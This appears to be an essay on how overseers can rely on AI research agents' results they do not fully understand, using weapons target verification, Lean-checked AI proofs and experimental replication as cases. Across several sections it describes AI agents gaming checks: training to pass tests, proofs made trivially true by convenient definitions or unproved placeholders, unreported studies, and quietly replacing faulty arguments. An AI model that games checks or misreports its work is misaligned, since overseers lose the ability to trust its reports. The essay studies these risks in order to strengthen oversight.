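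Scientists have always worked with flawed evidence and still made progress. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. An overseer might therefore accept an imperfect assessment and expect later research to correct it.

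Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the strongest grounds for this hope. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, in which researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. People have a good record of judging such work. He is less optimistic about conceptual questions, where people can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and have to judge an argument by thinking about it. He proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

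Bowkis and colleagues reply that correction by iteration works best where people can test ideas easily. It has worked better in physics than in psychology. It can also be slow. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which appeared in 2010 and came into wide use, but no one found a gap in its proof for thirteen years.

A delay like that may do little harm in mathematics, but it can be disastrous if people act on the error in the meantime. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while an experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what the drug does in a person. A company that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade, lose some money and try again. Developers can't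 use the same trial and error with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, because releasing a dangerously misaligned one would cause a catastrophe before they could correct its training.

Carlsmith accepts that this last experiment is off limits, but he doesn't think that makes the other evidence useless. He can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even though he has never tested this. But that confidence also draws on long experience of other people who have held knives, and there is no such experience with AI systems more capable than any that exist. Carlsmith grants that new capabilities can bring new problems and that a capable system might subvert the tests, but he expects researchers to be able to study each more capable system directly, as long as it doesn't immediately have the means to take over.

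The dispute therefore depends on how well evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. Griffin identifies this as a crux, along with whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps. Smooth growth would favour Carlsmith's position, because each new system would closely resemble one that people have already studied.

An overseer doesn't have to settle the general question, because some errors do more harm than others. If she wrongly approves a training recipe, the company may waste a training run, learn from it and go back to the old recipe. If she wrongly approves a new research agent, that agent will help produce the evidence about its successor. Suppose the company approves five generations in a row, each with the 1 in 11 risk from the example. If the risks are independent, there is a 38% chance that at least one of the five is unsafe. Restricting what each new agent may do reduces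 the harm from an error and gives the company more time to learn from it and correct it.

Iteration can also weaken the tests. Suppose the new model fails two of the ten studies and the company retrains it until it passes them all. The company may have removed the fault, or it may have only taught the model to pass the tests. Carlsmith argues that people shouldn't assume the model has only learned to pass, and that it matters a great deal whether the company trained on the test or only used it to check the outcome. The overseer can't tell which happened from ten favourable results, so she needs to know how many attempts they took and what the company changed each time.

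### What to establish before relying on the evidence

Before she relies on a body of evidence, an overseer should be able to say:

- what the evidence supports, and for which model and which uses
- who or what has checked each important result, and what nobody has checked
- which assumptions, data and tools several results share, and how likely each is to be wrong
- which results would fail together, and whether they would still look favourable if they did
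- what evidence points the other way, including studies that agents started and did not report
- how the company would discover that the conclusion was wrong, and whether it could still reverse the decision by then

She doesn't need precise probabilities for this. She might say that agents have reviewed all ten studies and people have reviewed three. All ten assume a theory that nobody has tested on a model this capable, and if the theory is wrong, the studies would probably still look favourable. She therefore puts the risk nearer to 1 in 11 than to 1 in 59,000. That may be low enough for a restricted trial that the company can stop, but it is too high for a deployment that it can't undo.

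She also knows to ask next for a study that doesn't depend on the same theory. One favourable study of this kind, of equal quality, would reduce the risk from 1 in 11 to 1 in 31. Ten more studies that depend on the theory would leave the risk unchanged.

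## What verifying a target does and does not replace

Learning about an agent's dispositions, its methods and the state of the evidence takes a lot of work. An overseer might hope to avoid most of it by checking the result instead. The law of war has a similar check, called target verification, in which someone confirms before an attack that the object they intend to strike is a lawful target. A pilot who knows that the target is lawful does not seem to need to know how the missile's software works.

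### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives. This includes checking that the targets are not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, such as a hospital. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If they later learn that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

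Many states understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. The duty to verify a target therefore doesn't require a fixed number of sources or a fixed amount of time. A staff with a week to study a compound has to check more than a crew under fire does.

The person who releases the weapon may do none of this checking. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a routine mission, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud, with bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package that includes a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of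 the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.

The pilot cannot see the compound and typically doesn't try to confirm it by eye. The pilot flies within range and presses a switch when the bomb's computer indicates the moment, but does not gather intelligence about the target or analyze whether the strike is legal.

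### Why the pilot can ignore the software

This pilot does not need to know how the bomb processes satellite signals. Intelligence staff have established that the compound is military, and engineers have tested the bomb and know how far it tends to miss. Knowing more about the guidance software would not change the pilot's decision, so reliability can replace understanding here, as it can for the computer simulations that Durán and Formanek defend.

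The argument works because the bomb does not select its target. *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes's discussion paper for Article 36, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". With an artillery shell or a GPS-guided bomb, a person chooses the place and time, so verifying what is there also verifies what the weapon will hit. A naval mine has only a description of its target, such as a certain sound or pressure, and explodes when something matches it.

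An operator can't verify the target of the second kind of weapon in the same way, because nobody has chosen a particular object when she activates the weapon. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), she may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike. She can confirm that there are enemy tanks in a valley and that she may lawfully attack them, but whether the weapon strikes one of those tanks depends on how it distinguishes a tank from everything else there.

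### Ekelhof's objection

Ekelhof thinks people debating autonomous weapons exaggerate how much control individual operators have now. Like Trabucco, she objects that they look mainly at the moment a weapon is used and assume that the operator of a conventional weapon makes an informed decision then. The F-16 pilot in her example relies instead on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Pilots who receive a target in mid-flight may know even less, sometimes not even the type of target. She proposes asking how the military organisation as a whole controls targeting decisions, since many people share that control at different stages.

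She is right about the pilot, but sharing control does not reduce how much the organisation has to know. In her example, the pilot relied on one person to examine the compound, another to estimate the harm to civilians, and a third to match the weapon to the target. If a weapon selects its own target from a category, no analyst has examined the particular vehicle it strikes, so nobody fills the first of those roles. An organisation that appeals to shared control should be able to name who knows each thing that matters and show that the knowledge reaches whoever needs it.

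### What the weapon will treat as a target

The most important thing to know about a weapon that strikes a "what" is its target profile, which Moyes defines as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. The profile of a typical anti-personnel mine is a weight of more than 10 kg. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but a child, a cow or a car also fits that profile. A typical anti-vehicle mine has a profile of more than 150 kg, which fewer things match.

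A target profile is only a proxy, because no sensor measures whether something is a lawful target. The weapon responds to weight, heat, sound or a radar signature. As Moyes argued in 2016, the commander has to know what else fits the profile besides the intended targets. He now adds that the commander does not have to know the sensor values that trigger the weapon.

He gives the example of a weapon that finds vehicles by the heat of their engines. Suppose a commander has verified that there is one enemy tank in an area and launches one of these weapons, which will strike once. If the tank is the only vehicle there, the weapon can hit nothing else. If there are also nine civilian cars, and the weapon is equally likely to find any of the ten vehicles first, it has a 90% chance of striking a car. The commander verified the tank equally well in both cases. To see the difference, she needs to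 know that the weapon doesn't distinguish tanks from cars, and that there are cars in the area.

She depends on testers for the first of these facts. Moyes warns against testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets only armoured vehicles. That test can measure how often the weapon recognises a tank, but a weapon with a perfect score could still strike every warm bus. Testers also have to show it objects that aren't valid targets to find its false-pass rate, the share of those objects it accepts as targets.

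Machine learning makes this harder because people may be unable to tell which features a system has learned to respond to, and the objects that fool it may not look like targets to a person. Testers then can't work out in advance which objects to try. Moyes proposes a ban on systems that apply force under conditions people cannot effectively understand, and on systems that could change their own conditions for applying force. If a system revises its target profile after launch, it is using a profile that neither the testers nor the commander assessed.

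Some participants in the international debate have suggested giving weapons a second set of profiles, for things they must not strike, such as ambulances. This could prevent some deaths, but a weapon that fails to recognise an object as protected has not verified that it is a lawful target. Moyes points out that the approach also reverses the legal presumption that an object is civilian unless there is evidence that it isn't.

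### Effects and changes in the target area

A commander who knows that a compound is military still doesn't know how far a bomb's fragments will fly, or whether the blast will reach the houses next door. Article 57 therefore covers the choice of weapon and the expected harm to civilians separately from verification. In Ekelhof's example, specialists estimated that the risk to civilians was low if the attackers used certain measures to limit the damage. The attackers don't need to be able to repeat the estimate, but they need to know that it depends on those measures.

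Verification can also go out of date. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. An analyst could have correctly identified the bus as a military objective while it carried soldiers, and the strike would still hit a civilian bus. The ICRC considers this much less likely with objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to those targets.

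The commander needs to know how long her verification will stay valid, which depends on why the target is lawful. A tank will probably still be a military objective tomorrow. But if a building is a lawful target only because soldiers are inside it, the verification may lapse when they leave, so someone has to keep watching the building or check again before the strike.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

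Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can launch interceptors automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

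The crew's check could not distinguish a missile from a friendly jet with a faulty transponder, because neither would have answered the query. The board thought the Tornado was probably such a jet. The symbol on the screen only repeated the system's own classification, so it added no evidence. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew did not have the fuller picture of the airspace that other units could have given them.

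The board found that the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Patriot's designers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world, not on the threat from Iraq. In Moyes's terms, the Tornado fell within the target profile. The crew had completed their training, but it focused on recognising generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms.

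On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre reports that the officer in charge told the battery to bring its launchers to readiness but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. Knowing what the system would do in that mode would have been enough for the officer to prevent the launch, even without any knowledge of the classification software.

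A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software, an arrangement designed for heavy missile attacks. In about 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A battery was therefore far more likely to see a friendly aircraft than a missile, so even a low misclassification rate was dangerous.

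John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests before the war had shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked, but that the operators' training did not include this warning. The shared control that Ekelhof describes can fail in this way, when others in the organisation know about a problem but the crew with a minute to decide does not.

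### Brief checks in Gaza

Verification can also fail when a person's only job is to verify. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war officers often approved these suggestions with hardly any review. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

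The officers also said that before approving this use, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred suggestions and found that about 10% were wrong. Checking a target's sex would hardly reduce that rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, 90 of the 100 people wrongly marked are men, and everyone correctly marked is a man. The check would remove ten errors, leaving 90 among 990 suggestions, or 9.1%.

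Some of the reported failures came later in the process. The sources described cases in which another system signalled that a target had entered his home, but the strike came hours afterwards and nobody confirmed that he was still there. In at least one case he was not, and the strike killed other people.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

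The two accounts don't contradict each other on every point, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The officers are anonymous and their account covers a limited period, so it cannot show how often analysts made only a cursory check. But a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that the examinations were independent. Establishing that would require knowing what information the analysts looked at, whether it came from a source other than the system that made the suggestion, and how often they rejected a suggestion.

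### What states have agreed

For more than a decade, discussions among states under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have covered what operators of autonomous weapons must understand. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would forbid the use of such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It would also have them ensure that people understand what a system can and can't do and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

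The draft proposes to secure this understanding through testing, including realistic simulations of the system in use, and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the measures on training and clear displays, and called users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control. That phrase fits Moyes's view that a commander must know what a system will do but need not know how it computes it.

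The draft is weaker on checking understanding. It lists what states should provide but doesn't require operators to show what they have learned, so a Patriot crew with complete but misdirected training might have satisfied it.

The text then became a little weaker still. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair told delegates that he had changed a paragraph because "an understanding is difficult to ensure", and that the new version would ensure only that it "can be understood". An accurate manual would help to satisfy the new wording even if no operator had read it.

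The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) says that 128 states supported the agreement. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair says that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. He adds that its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

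Just before the adoption, the chair also recorded how the group distinguished targets that people choose from targets that a weapon chooses. According to a UN transcript of the session, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If people specify only a category and the system decides which objects in it to engage, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. This is close to Moyes's distinction, and it separates attacks whose targets people can verify beforehand from those where they can verify only that the category is lawful.

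States read the agreement differently. Türkiye declared that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. A commentary from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, concludes that the report adds little to existing law. If so, those who plan an attack still have roughly the same duty to verify the target under Article 57.

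The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument. A News reported that they will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

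### When checking the object is enough

Checking a target can replace knowing how the mechanism works if someone has tested the mechanism in similar conditions and the check uses information that doesn't come from the mechanism. The planners of the F-16 mission learned about the compound from intelligence, not from the bomb, so the mission meets both conditions if the bomb was tested in similar weather. The Patriot crew's situation met neither condition. Patriot's designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, and the crew had little to go on besides the system's own display and a query that could fail if a transponder was broken.

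The second condition can fail in part, which is harder to notice. Suppose that 2 of every 100 objects a system labels as missiles are friendly aircraft. An operator can look up each object in a separate record of flights, which identifies 90% of friendly aircraft. If the record's failures are unrelated to the system's mistakes, about 0.2% of the objects that pass her check will be friendly. If she checks by rereading the system's display, the figure stays at 2%.

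Suppose that half of the system's mistakes happen because an aircraft's transponder is broken, and that the flight record also relies on transponders. The record then misses all of those aircraft but still identifies 90% of the others. About 1.1% of the objects that pass her check are friendly, more than five times as many as she would expect if she assumed the record was independent of the system. To find this out, she needs to know that both rely on the transponder, but she doesn't need to understand the classification software.

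Before relying on a check of a research agent's result, such as a training recipe, an overseer should know which model sizes and tasks the check covers, where its questions and scoring come from, and what has changed since someone ran it. If she confirms a benchmark score by rerunning the agent's own evaluation script, she is relying on the same source twice.

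## Formal proofs that no person has to follow

An overseer who reruns an agent's evaluation script still depends on the agent, because the agent wrote the script. She can check a mathematical proof without depending on the agent by running it through a proof assistant such as Lean. Cases where nobody has read the whole proof are the best evidence that a check can replace understanding. In November 2026, for example, experts certified a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics a day after its release, although nobody had read it in full.

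### Three levels of checking

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe three levels at which people can trust a result. At the mechanical level, a program checks a proof, repeats a computation or runs a test. At the agent level, another agent reviews the argument, compares the result with earlier work and considers whether it matters. At the human level, people do the same. People are less likely than agents to share the author's blind spots, but they have much less time, whereas agents can review cheaply and repeatedly.

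A mechanical check of a proof can be more reliable than either kind of judgement. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which shops stack oranges. Referees spent years checking a proof of it and could not certify that it was correct. Mathematicians then took more than a decade to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014.

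### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof starts from a statement in a programming language. For example, to state that the sum of two even numbers is even, somebody first defines a number as even if it is twice some whole number. The formal statement is then that if *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, there is a whole number *n* for which *a* + *b* = 2*n*. The proof supplies *n* = *k* + *m* and shows in small steps that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).

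A program called the kernel checks these steps. It accepts the last one because Lean's library already contains the rule that allows it. If the proof had supplied *n* = *km* instead, no rule would turn 2*k* + 2*m* into 2*km*, and the kernel would reject the proof. A proof of a research result works the same way, but with far more steps. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. A large shared library called Mathlib lets new proofs build on results that Lean has already checked.

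The kernel checks a proof without any information about how the agent found it. Unlike a benchmark score, a proof is just as good if the agent discarded thousands of failed attempts first, because an invalid step can't pass by luck. The agent's dispositions don't matter either, as long as it can't interfere with the check.

### What someone still has to know

A proof that passes the checker can be wrong only if it relies on an unproved assumption or the checker has a fault. A correct proof can still prove the wrong statement. Someone therefore has to know which axioms the proof uses, whether the checker is sound, and whether the formal statement and its definitions express the original claim.

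The axioms are the easiest to check. Lean has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result without proof while working on something else. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs because they relied on this placeholder. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so an overseer who asks for the list will find such gaps.

A bad definition is harder to notice. Suppose an agent claims to have proved that no training recipe in a certain family lowers a model's score. It takes a score to be the number of questions answered correctly, which is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and defines

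change = new score − old score.

Its theorem is that the change is at least zero for every recipe in the family. Lean accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it returns zero. If a model answers 720 questions correctly with the old recipe and 700 with the new one, the change is 700 − 720 = 0. The theorem therefore holds for every recipe, however bad, because no natural number is less than zero. If the agent had defined scores as integers, which include negative numbers, the change in this example would be −20 and the theorem would be false.

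Checking the proof again would not help, because the proof is valid. The overseer has to read the definition and know how Lean subtracts.

Mistakes of this kind happen in real work. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention that for one group of agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In a formalisation of kinetic theory, a human reviewer found a statement that was true only because a class of functions it referred to contained just the zero function. A 2026 audit of the problem sets used to test AI systems in Lean found hundreds of defects, including theorems whose conditions nothing can meet.

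The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so they take much less time to read, but reading them still requires knowledge of the subject. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, observes that some checks are limited in scope and take little effort, while others require nearly the competence to do the work. Comparing a formal statement with a claim can be either kind, easy if the statement uses only familiar definitions and much harder if the agent has invented fifty new ones.

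The checker can also be faulty. Because of one faulty checker, 81 of Gusev and Bernal Neira's bounds lost their certified status. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people.

### Two results on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a number and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a simple estimate. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of the zeros lie on one line, except for some well-understood ones called trivial zeros.

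In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, which falls short of the full hypothesis but improves on the previous best of about 42%. It proved the same bound for zeros on the line that are also simple, meaning not repeated, for which the previous best was about 41%. In the process, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents.

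According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked at specific gaps, and Lean checked a formal version. A later, independent proof reached the same bounds by a different method. Anyone who distrusted the human review, the Lean check or the second proof could therefore rely on the other two.

A proof of the whole hypothesis followed three months later, but people had read far less of it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read the code. Alpöge chose the approach, but he acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reported in *With AI, scientists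 may solve their hardest problems*.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was easier to check than for most results, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this definition exactly, so neither he nor Claude could have made the problem easier by choosing a convenient one.

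According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked the proof's axioms and found that it used only Lean's three standard ones. He also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This gives some protection against a bad definition, because a mistake in one statement would probably not carry over to a statement about different mathematical objects.

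Several programs then checked the proof itself. On Sutherland's test, con-leche took about three and a quarter minutes and nanoda took about 28 minutes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche and a third checker come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the outcome. An overseer should insist on this precaution for any proof by an agent, because the agent might otherwise be able to influence the check.

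The certification is very strong evidence for the hypothesis, although some doubt always remains about the checkers and the people who vetted the statement. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the hypothesis or any of six other "Millennium" problems. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it considers a solution only once it has been in a qualifying publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

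### A Navier–Stokes proof that does not match its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Another Millennium problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can. A group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, had found a proof 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

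The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth, and C and D require a proof that they can break down. The proof addresses C and D, in which an outside force may push the fluid. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The company released a 166-page paper along with the Lean code, and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the code doesn't confirm the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its derivatives using up to four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. A later bound on the fluid's pressure differs between the paper and the code, in both its terms and the argument for it.

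To show how such mismatches arise, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The Lean proof is valid, but it does not confirm the original argument. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, an agent has a reason to repair or replace a faulty argument instead of reporting the fault.

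They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever finish. No program can do that in all cases. This rules out a universal method for checking translations, but people can still check a particular one, as the paper shows with two examples.

The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the Lean code does not show that the paper's argument is correct.

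Independent review of the paper has been slow. The Clay institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). In early November, mathematicians were still trying to follow it. Later that month, Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem.

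### Statements for other people to check

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the results without them could contain errors. An overseer should treat those results like any other unreviewed claims.

Even when a manuscript has a Lean proof, someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim. If this took an expert half a day for each manuscript, all 722 would take 361 working days. This comparison took only a day for the Riemann proof because there was a single famous statement to check, Mathlib already contained it, and dozens of people helped. Most research results have none of these advantages.

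Another OpenAI result shows that people can check the statement of a proof even when hardly anyone can follow the proof itself. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one Millennium problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first part. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked whether about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. But they wrote of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

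The physicists established what the proof was about and left the mechanism to others, roughly as intelligence staff do for a pilot's target. By 12 November, the committee had published the code but not the written proof, so outsiders could check the result but had little chance to learn from the argument.

### Reading a checked proof

For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following it, so anyone who accepted a proof usually also learned why the theorem was true. Lean can check a proof that no person has followed, so mathematicians can now accept a theorem without learning why it is true. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believed the Navier–Stokes proof told NPR that they had gained very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written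 for humans", but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

The mathematician Terence Tao argues that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting other mathematicians to accept them. He thinks people should still read checked proofs to understand them. Part of a proof's value lies in methods they can reuse. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that deeper insight into the Navier–Stokes equations would probably provide "a new toolkit" for understanding complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. Knowing only that a singularity can occur doesn't provide those tools.

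Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that such reading is valuable, but they call it learning rather than review. They argue that nobody needs to read a proof to know it is valid once a machine has checked it.

They are right, but only about the version of the theorem that the machine has checked. If a researcher wants to use the four-derivative bound from OpenAI's paper in work on another equation, she can't cite the Lean code as support, because it contains only the weaker, five-derivative version. Someone has to review that part of the paper or formalise the stronger bound. An overseer should therefore ask which results the company will use, and whether the formal proof contains each of them.

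### Decisions that a checked proof leaves open

An overseer can accept a theorem that she doesn't understand once someone competent has confirmed the statement, the axioms and the checker. With the proof checked, she needs to know almost nothing about the agent's dispositions and methods to make this decision. Other decisions about the theorem still require an understanding of the subject.

A formal check does not show how much a theorem matters. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American) that most experts care about fluids that break down without an outside force, while OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived force. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him. The agents answered the official problem as Clay posed it in 2000, which allows such a force, so the Lean check could not have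 revealed that mathematicians wanted a different problem solved.

An AI research agent might prove that a training method never makes a model less honest, given a mathematical description of training and a definition of honesty. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions. Whether the assumptions describe the real system remains a scientific question, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out about physics.

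An overseer also has to decide what the agents should work on next. After OpenAI's announcement, a company might have wanted to use another 130 billion tokens to extend the proof to fluids without an outside force. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. A company that knew why the method needed the force, and not just that the theorem was true, would have known that the attempt would be a waste. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed a breakdown without any force, but they have not yet released a data file that others need in order to check a key step.

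Even after a proof has been checked, the overseer still has to decide whether to release the result. Suppose an agent proves that a fast algorithm can break a widely used form of encryption. Publishing the proof could do enormous harm if it is valid, but might do very little if it is flawed. The overseer needs to know who could use the algorithm and how long replacing the encryption would take.

Most claims in AI research are not theorems. An overseer can't use Lean to find out whether a new training recipe saves 10% of computing power, because the answer depends on how real models behave during training.

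## Tests and replication of experimental results

Unlike a sound proof checker, a check of an experiment, such as a trial of the training recipe, will sometimes pass a wrong result. An overseer who relies on such a check instead of understanding the work therefore needs to know which errors it can detect and how much a pass should raise her confidence in the result.

### Five checks

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
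|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, which the agent sets aside before training | A model that memorised its training examples | Faults throughout the dataset, such as wrong labels |
| A hidden benchmark, which the agent never sees | Work tuned to the tests the agent knew about | Any property that the benchmark doesn't measure |
| Rerunning the agent's code | Invented numbers and missing files | Mistakes in the code, which give the same wrong answer again |
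| Replication by a separate team | Lucky runs, faulty code and steps that the write-up omits | Assumptions that both teams share |
| Review by other AI models | Technical mistakes, and claims that the record contradicts | Mistakes that the reviewing models would also make |

Rerunning the original code is the least demanding test of a result, yet many published results fail it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. A failed rerun doesn't prove a result wrong, because the original authors may have lost a file. Agents have made reruns much easier. One agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

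Replication is more demanding because the second team writes its own code and collects its own data. Large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. To replicate the result for the training recipe, a separate team would write its own training code and choose its own test questions. A second group of agents running on the same model is only partly independent, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

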